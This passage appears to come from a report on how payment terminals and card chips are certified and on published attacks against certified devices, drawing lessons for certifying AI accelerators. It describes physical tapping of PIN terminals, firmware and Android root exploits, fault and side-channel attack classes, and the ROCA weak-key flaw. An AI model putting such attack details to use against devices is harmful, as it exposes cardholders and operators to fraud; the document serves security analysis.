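It is less clear how thoroughly anyone checks a terminal's manufacture, storage and transport before it reaches a shop. Version 6.1 collects answers about storage and transport, but nobody validates them. Yet the PCI Security Standards Council's 2020 guide tells laboratories to validate the life-cycle requirements by reviewing documents and looking for evidence that the manufacturer follows its procedures. Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* also dates laboratory testing of manufacturing and supply-chain security to the version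 5 series. Perhaps laboratories check the factory's procedures but not the later journey to the key-loading site. It is unclear whether version 7.0 resolved this.

### Card chips and composite evaluation

Keysight, which runs a laboratory that EMVCo recognises, describes the chip tests on its commercial website. Evaluators first study the design documents to work out where the chip is likely to be weak. This vulnerability analysis produces a prioritised list of attacks, so two chips may get quite different tests. The evaluators then measure the chip's power use and emissions, disturb its calculations to cause errors they can exploit, open it up, and attack its software. They assume an attacker with specialist equipment, good information and plenty of time.

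If EMVCo finds the laboratory's report unsatisfactory, it works with the laboratory until the report meets the requirements.

A payment card has several layers, and a laboratory doesn't have to repeat all the tests for each one. Under composite evaluation, the tests of one layer build on the certificate of the layer below:

| Layer | What the laboratory examines | What it can reuse |
|---|---|---|
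| Chip | The hardware and its built-in cryptographic software | Often a Common Criteria evaluation of the same chip |
| Platform | The operating system running on that chip | The chip's results |
| Finished card | The platform together with its payment applications | The results for the chip and, if available, the platform |

Chip makers often choose a Common Criteria evaluation for the first layer because they sell the same chip for identity documents and other government uses, and EMVCo accepts the results. In *EMVCo Security Evaluation Services*, the testing company SGS describes EMVCo's own evaluation as less focused on formal documentation. Even so, Keysight blames most delays on incomplete design documents or on failure to follow the chip's guidance.

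This guidance makes it safe to reuse certificates. A chip's certificate comes with instructions for the people who write software for it. For example, they might have to run a sensitive calculation twice and compare the answers, because the hardware alone cannot block every disturbance. If the operating system doesn't follow such an instruction, the card may be weak even if the chip is as strong as its certificate suggests. According to Keysight, whether the platform follows the guidance is the second-largest influence on how long a composite evaluation takes, after the state of the documentation.

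The card networks approve most finished cards, but EMVCo approves those that follow its Common Core Definitions, a shared card specification. EMVCo's *Common Core Definition (CCD) Approval Process* requires the chip to have a certificate first. The laboratories send their results to the card maker, which decides whether to submit the card to EMVCo. If EMVCo approves it, the letter of approval lasts three years.

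A terminal can also combine parts that already have their own approvals, such as the keypad and card reader in a ticket machine. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's guide, the laboratory that tests the whole machine should have access to the reports on its parts. But a different laboratory may have written those reports for a different manufacturer, who may not want to share them. If they aren't shared, the laboratory testing the machine has to do enough extra work to be sure of its conclusions, or turn the job down.

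Composite evaluation would suit an AI accelerator with a small security processor inside it. The manufacturer could have the security processor certified once and use it in several products. The certificate would not cover the rest of the chip, which is much larger, so a laboratory would still have to test how the two parts work together.

### What each party sees

| Party | Information |
|---|---|
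| Manufacturer | Its own design and the laboratory's findings |
| Laboratory | Samples, design documents and, where necessary, source code |
| Certifier | The laboratory's report; for terminals, also two stored samples and test data on request |
| Banks, shops and cardholders | The public listing; for terminals, also a security policy for users |

EMVCo publicly lists a chip's certificate only if the manufacturer asks, so the public may not even know that a chip has passed.

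The manufacturer learns about a bad result before the certifier does, and can often keep it from the certifier. A terminal maker can withhold consent to release the report, and a maker of Common Core Definitions cards can decide not to submit the product. Confidentiality is reasonable, since a report contains trade secrets and may describe attacks that nearly worked. But the certifier probably doesn't see every failure, and a manufacturer that dislikes one laboratory's findings could presumably try another.

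### Time and cost

No reliable public figures exist for how long an evaluation takes or what it costs. Manufacturers negotiate the price privately with the laboratory and pay the certifier a separate fee. PCI SSC also charges an annual fee for each current approval. Its guide says that a laboratory can generally start within two weeks of receiving everything it needs, but gives no typical duration. Keysight says only that the time depends on the type of evaluation, the complexity of the product and the state of its documentation. ENISA says evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a smartcard product, which gives a rough idea of how long one phase takes.

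GlobalPlatform (2025), an industry body that runs a related certification scheme for secure components, charges members $29,000 and other companies $38,000 to certify a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor. Laboratory fees are extra. These prices give some idea of what EMVCo and PCI SSC charge for certification, though their fees may be quite different.

Even an expensive evaluation would add little to the cost of each unit of a product that sells in the millions. A hypothetical $1 million evaluation would cost about six cents per card if the manufacturer sold 17 million cards of that design. For an accelerator that sold only 5,000 units, it would cost $200 each, which is still small next to a price of tens of thousands of dollars. Delay might be a bigger problem for AI chips, because manufacturers replace their designs often and a late certificate could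 use up much of a product's time on the market.

### Who checks the laboratories

In May 2025 EMVCo recognised 14 independent laboratories, 12 of them in the European Union. EMVCo says it audits security evaluation laboratories before it recognises them.

EMVCo's *Laboratory Recognition Process* gives more detail about the laboratories that do functional testing. Each laboratory chooses an auditor from those EMVCo has qualified. The auditor examines the laboratory's independence, physical and computer security, internal procedures and compliance with ISO 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. EMVCo then reads the audit report and decides whether to recognize the laboratory. The security laboratories presumably face checks at least as strict, since they handle more sensitive information.

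EMVCo sometimes attaches conditions to its recognition of laboratories. In a letter of accreditation, EMVCo (2024) put one laboratory on probation and required it to pass an interim audit to show that it had fixed the problems found in an earlier audit. This suggests that the audits are more than a formality, although the problems may have had nothing to do with security testing.

EMVCo received accreditation in December 2024 under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products. EMVCo's *Proven evaluation programme promotes cybersecurity in payments* (2024) presents this as independent confirmation that its process is competent, consistent and impartial. Because the standard covers how a certifier operates, accreditation gives some assurance that EMVCo treats manufacturers alike and follows its own rules, but much less assurance that its laboratories find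 the attacks that matter.

Contact between specialists may be a better safeguard for technical skill. EMVCo's security group supports the Joint Hardware Attack Subgroup, a European forum that advises on how to rate attacks and interpret the rating method. Laboratories that rate the same attack in the same way have less room to compete by being lenient.

### Renewal and expiry

An approval reflects the attacks known when the laboratory tested the product, so both schemes put an end date on it. EMVCo requires a review against the latest threats before it extends a chip's certificate. It charges a fee for this, and also for extending an expired certificate.

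A terminal has two expiry dates, one for its firmware and one for the device as a whole. Version 6 of the standard introduced a three-year limit on firmware. According to Digital Guardian's *PCI SSC Releases New Standard to Secure Devices*, the limit is meant to maintain protection as vulnerabilities evolve. The calendar year of approval counts as the first year, so the first period is usually shorter than three full years. For example, firmware approved at any time in 2020 first expired on 31 December 2022 and expires again every three years after that.

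To renew the firmware's approval, the manufacturer has a laboratory check it against seven requirements, and the Council has to approve the report before 1 May of the following year. The requirements cover the separation of applications, unnecessary functions, remote access, malformed input and the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities. None of them involves drilling into the case, so a firmware renewal won't reveal that older terminals are vulnerable to a newly invented way through a tamper mesh.

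The manufacturer must also submit a yearly statement that it has not changed the firmware without permission. If it does not, the Council stops processing its new reports.

Most changes to an approved terminal go through a delta evaluation, in which the laboratory considers only what has changed. If the change doesn't harm security, a letter to the Council is enough. If it could, the laboratory retests the affected requirements, normally using the major version of the standard that the terminal originally passed and the Council's latest guidance on those requirements. Delta evaluations keep security fixes quick and fairly cheap, but they also let an old terminal receive many updates without anyone testing the whole device against newer attacks.

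A delta evaluation cannot move a terminal to a newer major version. A terminal needs a full evaluation under the current version to keep its approval past its expiry date. *PCI Compliance for Legacy Devices*, by the consultancy Tevora, says approvals typically last five to six years. A composite terminal takes the earliest expiry date among its parts.

### What happens to equipment already in use

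A terminal still works after its approval expires. The PCI Security Standards Council keeps a separate public list of devices with expired approval, and manufacturers can still submit firmware fixes for them through delta evaluations. According to the Council's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?*, each card network decides whether shops may keep buying and using an expired terminal.

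The networks and the Council have reason to be flexible, because replacing terminals costs shops money. According to VikingCloud's *PTS POI v3 Device Expiration*, Visa announced in 2018 that version 3 terminals would no longer be acceptable, but the deadline later slipped. Tevora also describes an exception for terminals in approved encryption services, which protect card data from the terminal to a secure decryption point. These terminals can stay in use for up to five years after their approval expires. Added to Tevora's figure for a typical approval, this means a shop could be using a design ten or eleven years after its evaluation.

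The payment company Bluefin warns that terminals approved under version 1.0, which expired in April 2014, may not withstand the latest attacks. But an expired approval isn't evidence of a flaw, and researchers may have recently found flaws in terminals whose approvals are still current.

The Council can also withdraw an approval early, for example after criminals compromise a device. It warns buyers to check its website rather than trust an approval letter, which may be out of date. Here too, the Council's decision affects the listing, and the card networks decide what shops must do with their existing terminals.

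A shop can unknowingly invalidate the approval of its own terminals. The PCI Security Standards Council's FAQs generally rule out plastic covers over the PIN keypad, because a cover could hide a bug or signs of tampering. Adding network services that the manufacturer's security guidance doesn't allow also voids the approval for those terminals until the changed device passes a delta evaluation.

Cards are simpler in one respect, because banks replace them regularly. EMVCo does not require anyone to use certified chips, so the card networks and banks decide whether a newly discovered weakness justifies replacing cards early. The owner of an AI data centre would probably resist early replacement much more strongly than a shop or a bank. A scheme for accelerators would therefore need rules, agreed in advance, for chips whose certificates have lapsed.

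### Whether the manufacturer should choose the laboratory

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, blame incentives for much of the weakness in terminal certification. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and will naturally prefer one that charges little and tests leniently, so laboratories competing for business are under pressure to be lenient. A certifier could stop this by refusing to recognise lenient laboratories. According to the paper, however, certifiers appeared never to have withdrawn a licence, for fear of undermining confidence in the system.

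The people who stood to lose from fraud had no say in the testing. British banks often blamed fraud on customers, arguing that anybody whose card and PIN had been used must have been careless. Cardholders and small shops could not organise to commission their own evaluations, and they could not check the official ones because the reports were secret. Competition between terminal makers gave them little protection, because two companies controlled most of the market and most shops took whatever terminal their bank offered.

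The three researchers recorded card details and PINs from two approved terminals with very cheap tools, although Visa's criteria were supposed to make this expensive or detectable. In November 2007 they sent their findings to Visa, the two manufacturers, the British banks' trade association APACS, and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain. They asked to see the evaluation reports and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval.

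APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in use. It said the attack was harder than the researchers claimed and criminals had easier ways to make money. It refused to name the laboratory and said it knew of no credible evaluation method that made reports public. GCHQ's reply undercut this last claim, because reports on products certified under Common Criteria must be public. APACS had described the Ingenico terminal as "Common Criteria Evaluated", but nobody had certified it under that scheme, so no government body had supervised the evaluation. VeriFone, which had acquired the maker of the other terminal, referred the researchers to APACS, Visa and GCHQ. Ingenico and Visa did not answer.

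The case shows that laboratories missed an easy attack, but not why. Drimer and colleagues themselves suggest another cause. The requirements may have been impossible to meet, because perhaps no small, cheap terminal could protect the unencrypted connection between the card and the reader. This defends the engineers who designed the terminals better than it defends the laboratories, which ought to fail a product if they find a requirement impossible. Still, two terminals are a small sample of the more than 200 types that manufacturers had offered in Europe, and an honest evaluator can overlook a simple attack.

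As a remedy, the researchers proposed paying outsiders to find flaws. Each vulnerability would earn a compulsory reward of $10,000 in a product certified at Common Criteria level EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4, the next level up. The certification body would pay, so a careless laboratory would cost its own supervisor money. The reward would also depend on responsible disclosure, to limit the risk of criminals using the flaw first. This addresses the incentive problem directly, but it does little for products that independent researchers cannot easily obtain, which could include the most expensive AI hardware.

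Today's safeguards answer part of the criticism. The certifiers review each report themselves, and EMVCo audits its laboratories. Some laboratories also have their own rules. For example, Applus+ Laboratories' *Evaluate IC, Platform and application security to obtain EMVCo Certification* says its engineers never take part in developing products, to keep the company impartial. A laboratory also has a lot to lose if a certifier stops recognising it. But manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories, and the full reports remain confidential.

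There is little evidence that these safeguards work. The probation letter shows that EMVCo follows up on some audit findings, but researchers have found flaws in certified chips that laboratories had missed. Laboratories would occasionally miss flaws even with perfect incentives. It would help to know how often products fail, how often certifiers reject reports and how many laboratories have lost their recognition, but no such figures seem to be public.

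Unlike a cardholder, a government that wanted to rely on protected AI accelerators could choose and pay the laboratory itself, insist on reading the full report, and ask a second laboratory to attack the same chip.

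## Researchers' attacks on certified terminals

Laboratories' full reports are confidential, so most public evidence of how well approved terminals withstand attack comes from independent researchers. Drimer and colleagues describe their 2008 study as the first open evaluation of a PIN entry device. They used household objects to get past the physical protection of two models. Most researchers since then have attacked the software, and some also gained access to customers' PINs.

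### The 2008 Cambridge experiment

The researchers bought two Ingenico i3300s and two Dione Xtremes online for less than $20 apiece. They used one of each model to study the design and the other to carry out the attack. Nobody stopped the purchases, so a criminal could have done the same research just as cheaply.

Visa had approved both models under criteria that required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device, the terminal would detect a PIN-stealing bug, planting the bug would take more than ten hours, or planting it would cost more than $25,000. According to Drimer and colleagues, neither terminal met any of these conditions.

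The researchers tapped the unencrypted line between the terminal and the card rather than attack the well-protected cryptographic keys. The line carried both the PIN and a copy of the magnetic stripe data, so one tap captured everything needed to forge a card.

The Ingenico has a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards, and its designers did not intend this compartment to be tamper-proof. The terminal's mesh would have detected drilling through the circuit board from there, but the board already had holes, about a millimetre wide, for optional parts. The researchers reached the data line through one of these holes with a bent paperclip. This left no marks on the outside, and the compartment's cover would hide the tap from customers.

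The Dione has no such compartment. The researchers drilled a hole less than a millimetre wide in the back, where there was no mesh, and reached the line with a needle. In a shop, a customer would have to look very closely to notice a wire running from the terminal to a recorder under the counter.

Attaching the probe took minutes with some practice. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson wrote in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, an online summary of the work, that the equipment needed to record the data cost a couple of hundred pounds and that the attacker also needed some experience in digital design. A transaction takes up about a kilobyte, so even a small memory could store thousands.

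By a rough estimate on the EU's scale for enclosures, this attack took little effort. If a proficient attacker spent up to a month on the research, with two functional samples and standard tools, identification would score 8 points. Repeating the attack on a shop's terminal in under an hour would score another 8. The total of 16 only just reaches the "enhanced-basic" rating.

The researchers also tried the attack outside the laboratory, for the BBC programme *Newsnight*. With the owner's consent, they tapped a terminal in a London shop and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN during a transaction. The terminal's tamper detection did not react. A terminal that detects this sort of tap would be hard to build, because a good probe barely changes the signal. Drimer and Murdoch had previously connected a card to a terminal's slot through a two-metre cable, and the terminal could still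 communicate with the card.

The researchers also proposed a second attack, which they had not yet built. A criminal would slip a thin, flexible circuit, or "shim", into the card slot between the card and the reader's contacts, and it would transmit the data to a nearby receiver. The shim would avoid every tamper sensor and need no help from the shop's staff. None of the terminals they examined seemed to have a defence against it. The untested shim was weaker evidence than the tap, but the researchers relied on it for much of their argument that no cheap terminal could physically protect the card connection.

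### How the industry responded

APACS, the banks' trade association, had the findings for three months before it asked for clarification. It first did so on 22 February 2008, the day after it learned that *Newsnight* would cover the work. Both terminal models stayed in service, and Barclaycard was still offering the i3300 as its standard terminal.

According to Drimer and colleagues, the official Common Criteria website made one minor correction after they published their study, changing the name of its "List of Evaluated Products", which contained only certified products, to "Certified Product List".

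APACS argued that very few British terminals had been compromised and that banks' normal fraud checks had located those cases quickly. The experiment could not settle this, because it demonstrated an attack and its rough cost but did not measure how often criminals used it. The cost alone was enough to show that the terminals fell short of Visa's criteria, so APACS could have been wrong that the evaluations were sound even if tapping was rare.

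All the later research has the same limit. Researchers choose which terminals to study, often because a model is popular or easy to buy, and they seldom publish failed attempts. Their successful attacks therefore can't be used to estimate what share of approved terminals is vulnerable, let alone how much fraud results.

### Where the protected boundary lay

Drimer and colleagues concluded that the terminals' designers had put a lot of effort into protecting the wrong things. An industry insider who had helped design a closely related product told them that the requirements for individual modules met or exceeded best practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the security of the whole system.

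Most of the decisions behind the failure had a reasonable explanation. Banks chose cards that could not decrypt a PIN because this saved perhaps $1 per card across 70 million accounts. They kept a copy of the magnetic stripe's data on the chip so that older equipment would work. Terminal designers built meshes and switches around the processor that held the keys. Each group could assume that another group's work made up for its own limits, and nobody checked that the protected area enclosed all the data an attacker could use.

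Checking would have been hard work. The core EMV specifications came to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, and Visa published a further 810. Individual banks recorded other important choices in documents that outsiders could see only under a confidentiality agreement, if at all.

The researchers proposed a short, public document describing the system's security architecture. It would state, for each protected boundary, what an attacker outside could do, what data crossed it, what protection the data needed and what the boundary guaranteed to the parts inside. An evaluator could then follow each valuable item through the system and check every crossing.

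In a British card payment, the valuable items are the card details, the PIN and the amount on the screen. The PIN goes from the customer to the keypad, through the terminal and into the card. The card's chip protects its stored copy of the PIN, and the terminal's sensors protect its processor. Tracing the whole route makes it easy to see that the weak point is the connection between the chip and the processor.

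The same exercise shows where encryption can replace a physical barrier. If the terminal encrypts the PIN so that only the card can read it, an attacker can't steal the PIN by tapping the line unless they can turn the encryption off. A card tells the terminal which kinds of PIN check it supports, and on eight of the 15 cards the researchers examined, this list was unsigned, so an attacker could alter it in transit and make the terminal send the PIN in clear text.

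In 2002 Visa had recommended a similar fix for the card details, which was to give the chip's copy of the magnetic stripe data a different check value from the stripe itself. A forged stripe made from the chip's data would then fail at any bank that checked the value. APACS said that all British cards issued since January 2008 had this protection, but the researchers found new cards without it that February.

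An AI accelerator would need the same kind of check. A security processor might store the key to an encrypted model securely, but the chip has to decrypt the model to run it. If the decrypted model then travels over an exposed connection to memory, a tamper mesh around the key does not protect the model.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Derived Test Requirements* (2011) had separate tests for penetration of the card reader, visibility of the card slot, wires in the reader's construction, and protection of the PIN between the reader and the rest of the device. Version 6.1 still sets a minimum score for penetrating the reader. These requirements came after the Cambridge study, but the study may not have prompted them, since PCI was taking over terminal approval from the card networks at about the same time.

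These rules protect better against a needle inserted through the back of the case than against a shim. A visible slot helps a customer notice something sticking out of it, but a shim would be entirely inside. EMVCo's gradual withdrawal of clear-text PINs is closer to what the researchers wanted, because encrypting the PIN means its secrecy doesn't depend on the connection between card and terminal.

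### Getting in through the software

Software attacks can avoid the tamper sensors. SRLabs, a German security firm, found serious weaknesses in the most widely deployed terminal in Germany, including memory errors in its networking software that let an attacker run code on the terminal remotely.

*POSWorld*, by Stennikov and Yunusov, describes work from 2018 and 2019 on Ingenico's Telium 2 terminals and Verifone's VX and MX series. It cites public figures of 20 million terminals running Telium 2 and more than 7 million devices running the VX series' operating system. It also notes that the models in earlier published attacks were all certified at the time.

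The Telium 2 had pressure switches, a wire mesh and sensors for voltage, temperature and debugging equipment. When one tripped, the terminal erased its keys, logged the event and no longer ran its payment application normally. But the memory chip that held its software survived. The researchers read it with a soldering station, a heater and a memory programmer, and found the software was not encrypted.

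The researchers could then look for flaws that would work on other terminals without anyone opening the case. In the scoring rules' terms, the tamper sensors made identification more expensive, because the research used up a terminal, but hardly affected exploitation. A data centre with thousands of identical accelerators could easily spare one for such research.

The software contained fixed service passwords and a monitoring mode meant for developers. Researchers with physical access to a terminal could use these to read its files and run their own code. Positive Technologies, a security company involved in the work, said that most of the flaws required physical access but that an attacker could exploit some remotely.

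The Telium 2 has a separate encryption chip, which should protect PINs even from someone who controls the main processor, provided that each PIN goes directly from the keypad to the chip and reaches the main processor only in encrypted form. Stennikov and Yunusov found that payment software used at one of the banks they worked with received the PIN unencrypted before passing it to the chip, so malicious code on the main processor could copy it. The software also kept keys in ordinary storage, and these could be used to decrypt PINs in the terminal's log files.

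This was the same boundary problem as in 2008, but inside the terminal. Stennikov and Yunusov put more blame on the company that wrote the payment software than on Ingenico, and said that PCI's rules covered how sensitive data was stored and transmitted but were vague about how it was processed. Version 6.1 of the terminal standard leaves less room for such a design because it requires the PIN to be encrypted immediately.

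The Verifone terminals had no separate encryption chip, according to the two researchers, so an attacker who controlled the main software could capture PINs. On the VX 520 they found an undocumented program that gave access to the file system. Verifone had signed it, so the terminal accepted it as genuine. A signature check confirms where a program came from but not that it is safe. The researchers combined this program with a memory error to gain the highest level of control, and could then run unsigned programs.

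A researcher using the name trixr4skids had presented most of the MX series flaws at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2017, and Stennikov and Yunusov found them still present in the latest models two years later. Positive Technologies' *Fix issued for Verifone POS terminals* adds that an attacker could make a terminal display one amount and charge another. The displayed amount was the third item on the Cambridge researchers' list of things to protect.

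### Terminals that run Android

Many newer terminals run a version of Android, which makes it easier to add apps for shopkeepers but also gives attackers much more software to examine. The flaws in that software are often already known from phones.

The Polish company STM Cyber studied terminals from the Chinese manufacturer PAX because they were spreading quickly in Poland (The Hacker News, 2024). It found six flaws. CERT Polska (2024), Poland's computer emergency team, lists three that require physical access to a USB connection. The others can be exploited only by an attacker who can already run commands on the terminal.

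One of the USB flaws affected the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The PAX A920 rejected any bootloader without PAX's signature, but an error in its version check allowed an attacker to install an old signed one and bring back weaknesses that PAX had fixed. Any chip that accepts updates from its manufacturer, including an AI accelerator, needs protection against such downgrades.

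An attacker with root access to a PAX terminal (full control of its Android system) could interfere with the payment application and change the amount of a transaction. But the attacker could not read decrypted payment data, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities Expose PAX Payment Terminals to Hacking*. The damage was therefore more limited than on the Verifone terminals, even though the attacker controlled the operating system in both cases.

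In *Smarter is not always wiser*, Lell and Shriwas describe how their team of seven from SRLabs spent a week attacking a popular Android terminal, which they do not name. The terminal did not properly check part of its software at start-up, and a public exploit from 2020 gave the team root access. They could then intercept all the data the terminal processed, including card information, though they don't specifically mention PINs. They thought an attacker could do the same with a few minutes' access to the device in a shop, or somewhere in the supply chain before the shop received it.

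Other researchers have gained root access too. Aziz (2023) did so on a PAX A930 by combining several flaws, and the conference talk *Exploring and Exploiting an Android “Smart POS” Payment Terminal* (2024) describes root access that persists after a restart on another widely used model. These results are serious, but root access alone doesn't prove that PINs or keys were exposed. Exposure depends on whether a separate processor handles them and whether they ever leave that processor unencrypted.

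Lab401, which sells hacking tools, published an analysis of what appears to be a Yomani Touch, a terminal from the payment company Worldline. The researcher found debugging contacts on the outside of the case, so he could connect to them without disturbing the tamper sensors. The contacts gave him access to a root console that required no password. The terminal also accepted root logins over the network without a password, and an internet search found at least 61 of these terminals reachable online. The count does not show whether criminals had broken into any of them.

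Published accounts generally identify a terminal by its model and firmware, not by the version of the PTS standard it passed, so it is difficult to tell whether newer versions of the standard have produced more secure terminals. It is also often unclear whether the laboratory missed a flaw or a later update or another company's payment software introduced it.

### Repairs and how long they took

| Terminal | Access needed | Most serious result | Manufacturer's response |
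|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenico i3300 and Dione Xtreme (Drimer and colleagues) | Physical, for minutes | PINs and card details | No withdrawal; Ingenico did not reply and VeriFone, Dione's new owner, referred the researchers elsewhere |
| Ingenico Telium 2 (Stennikov and Yunusov) | Mostly physical | PINs and some keys, depending on the payment software | Confirmed a fix after almost two years |
| Verifone VX and MX (Stennikov and Yunusov) | Physical, or local access to the system | PINs and card details | Fixed in 2020, after a report in late 2019 |
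| PAX A930 (Aziz) | Ability to run commands | Root access | Patched within about six months |
| PAX A920 and other Android models (CERT Polska) | USB, or ability to run commands | Root access and altered amounts, but no decrypted payment data | Confirmed and patched |
| Unnamed Android terminal (Lell and Shriwas) | Physical, for minutes | Root access and card information | No response published |

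PAX fixed its terminals fairly quickly in most of these cases. It had also patched three flaws in its S920 and D210 models (Positive Technologies, 2021). But the last of the six flaws STM Cyber found took longer to fix. STM Cyber had reported its findings in May 2023, and the fix is in firmware dated 26 February 2024 (CERT Polska, 2024).

A patch protects only the terminals that receive it. Stennikov and Yunusov say that in November 2020 PCI issued an urgent update for terminals worldwide to address the Verifone flaws. Positive Technologies estimated that up to 90% of the affected terminals were still in use in shops, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Some models were near the end of their working lives, and the company suggested that shops ask for newer ones.

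The two terminals from 2008 were harder to repair. Drimer and colleagues doubted that anybody could patch them, because the weakness was partly in the circuit boards and partly in the millions of cards banks had already issued.

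## Researchers' attacks on certified security chips

A card chip has no battery to keep its sensors running, so its certificate mainly means that reading its secrets should take great skill and expensive equipment. Researchers have found ways around this protection in several certified chips, often ones from the German company Infineon Technologies, one of the three largest makers of secure chips. Most of the affected chips were in computers, identity cards and login tokens, not bank cards. The findings still matter for payments because manufacturers reuse chip designs and cryptographic software across all these products.

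### Three ways to attack a chip

Invasive probing is one of three classes of physical attack that evaluators test. The attacker dissolves the chip's packaging to expose the circuits, then reads data directly from the wires with microscopic needles. Reaching the wires may require cutting or rerouting a protective shield with a focused ion beam. Most of this equipment costs between €10,000 and €200,000, a range the EU classes as "specialised", and the best ion beam machines cost more. The attacker also needs an expert's knowledge of chip layout and will probably ruin several samples before succeeding.

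Fault injection means disturbing a running chip at a chosen moment to cause an error that an attacker can exploit. A very short drop in the supply voltage might make the chip skip the instruction that rejects a wrong PIN. In some RSA implementations, an attacker can work out the private key from a single faulty signature. Equipment for voltage disturbances can cost a few hundred dollars, while a laser that targets one small part of a chip generally costs tens of thousands. The attacker also needs some knowledge of the chip's software and a lot of patience to get the timing right.

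In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or computation time while it works normally. These can all vary slightly with the secret data. A probe, an oscilloscope and a computer, costing roughly €10,000 in total, may be enough. Most of the difficulty is in the analysis, which takes expertise in both cryptography and signal processing. Once an expert has written the analysis software, somebody less skilled may be able to repeat the attack.

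A chip could resist all three classes of attack and still produce weak keys because of a mathematical mistake in its software. This happened with ROCA, the most far-reaching of the cases below.

### Opening one chip under a microscope

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist who ran the consultancy Flylogic, presented an invasive attack on an Infineon trusted platform module (TPM) at the Black Hat conference near Washington. A TPM is a chip that stores a computer's keys separately from its main processor. LinuxSecurity's *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM chip* identifies the one he attacked as a member of the SLE 66CLX360PE family.

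Tarnovsky's 2010 slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, describe how he prepared the chip for the attack. He removed its packaging, photographed the layers of circuitry, checked for a protective mesh and traced the lines that carry data out of the memories. According to LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*, the work took six months and involved an electron microscope that retailed for about $70,000. The attack also depended on his years of experience.

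Tarnovsky said he could reach all the keys on the chip and almost all of its code. Redmondmag's *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (2010) reports that he had told Infineon roughly a month earlier and had not heard back. He had also copied data from licensing chips in products such as the Xbox 360.

Tarnovsky told CBS News that his technique would work on every Infineon chip based on the same design. *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that as many as 100 million computers and servers contained TPMs, though this includes TPMs from other manufacturers. But an attacker would still have to obtain each computer, remove its chip and repeat the delicate physical work. A manufacturer can't change the circuits of a chip it has already sold, so a lasting fix would require a new design.

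It is unclear whether the exact chip he opened had an EMVCo certificate. He demonstrated the attack on a computer's security chip, so it does not count as a theft of bank-card keys.

### ROCA: a shortcut in making keys

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that software in many Infineon chips had been generating weak RSA keys since at least 2012. An attacker could break such a key without physical access to the chip, using only the public key and enough computing time.

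An RSA private key is based on two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The public key contains their product, *N*, and RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from *N*. Software normally finds a prime by testing random numbers, which is slow on a small chip. Infineon's library apparently saved time by building its primes from a formula:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a known constant, the product of the first 39 primes for short keys and of more primes for longer keys. The last term is the remainder after dividing a power of 65537 by *M*. Only *k* and *a* are random, and both are fairly small. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits but only 99 bits of randomness, 37 from *k* and 62 from *a*.

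Keys made with this formula can be identified from the public key alone. Both primes have the same structure, so dividing *N* by *M* always leaves the same remainder as dividing some power of 65537 by *M*. An ordinary 512-bit key has about a 1 in 2^154 chance of having this property by accident. A laptop can run the check in microseconds, so an attacker could pick out weak keys from a huge collection before spending any money on breaking them.

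To break a key, the researchers used an algorithm published by Don Coppersmith in 1996, which can recover a whole prime from about half of the information in it. A correct guess of *a* gives the remainder of *p* after division by *M*, and the algorithm then finds *k*. At first there were far too many values of *a* to try. But *M* was much larger than the algorithm required, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller divisor of *M*, which left few enough remainders to try one by one.

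| Key length | Computing time, worst case | Rented from Amazon, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 CPU-hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97.1 CPU-days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 140.8 CPU-years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.84 × 10^25 CPU-years | Infeasible |
| 4,096 bits | 1.28 × 10^9 CPU-years | Infeasible |

An attack would need half of these amounts on average, and the work can be split across many processors. A 4,096-bit key is easier to break than a 3,072-bit one because the library used a larger *M* for the longest keys, which revealed more of the prime.

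The researchers broke several randomly chosen 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048-bit keys, they generated 137,000 on an affected card, picked the 24 easiest to attack and broke each within a week. They used these runs to calculate the full cost of an attack. That figure was soon out of date because, SecurityWeek reported, researchers had demonstrated a faster attack.

The affected chips were certified to Common Criteria level EAL5+ and to FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. The flaw therefore lasted at least five years in products that laboratories had examined closely. Nemec and colleagues note that Infineon supplied the library for certification only in compiled form. They also criticise the scoring rules for giving a product more points when its design is hard to obtain. Secrecy makes an attack harder to develop, but it also delays the discovery of mistakes.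 The researchers found ROCA without the source code, by looking for statistical patterns in many keys they had generated on the cards and exported.

### Repairing chips that were already in use

The researchers told Infineon in February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before going public. CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), the disclosure page of their laboratory at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, counts about 760,000 confirmed weak keys and says the true number could be 100 to 1,000 times higher.

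Weak keys were much more common in some products than in others. Nemec and colleagues found them in 10 of the 41 laptop models with TPMs they checked, and in 71,417 of 130,152 keys sampled from the Estonian identity card. All 4,414 keys they checked from Estonia's e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were weak. But they found only 15 distinct weak keys among more than 100 million certificates for secure internet connections.

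Some manufacturers could fix the problem with a software update. But many smartcards store the library in read-only memory, which nobody can update, so their owners had to replace the cards, generate the keys elsewhere and load them onto the chips, or switch from RSA to another algorithm.

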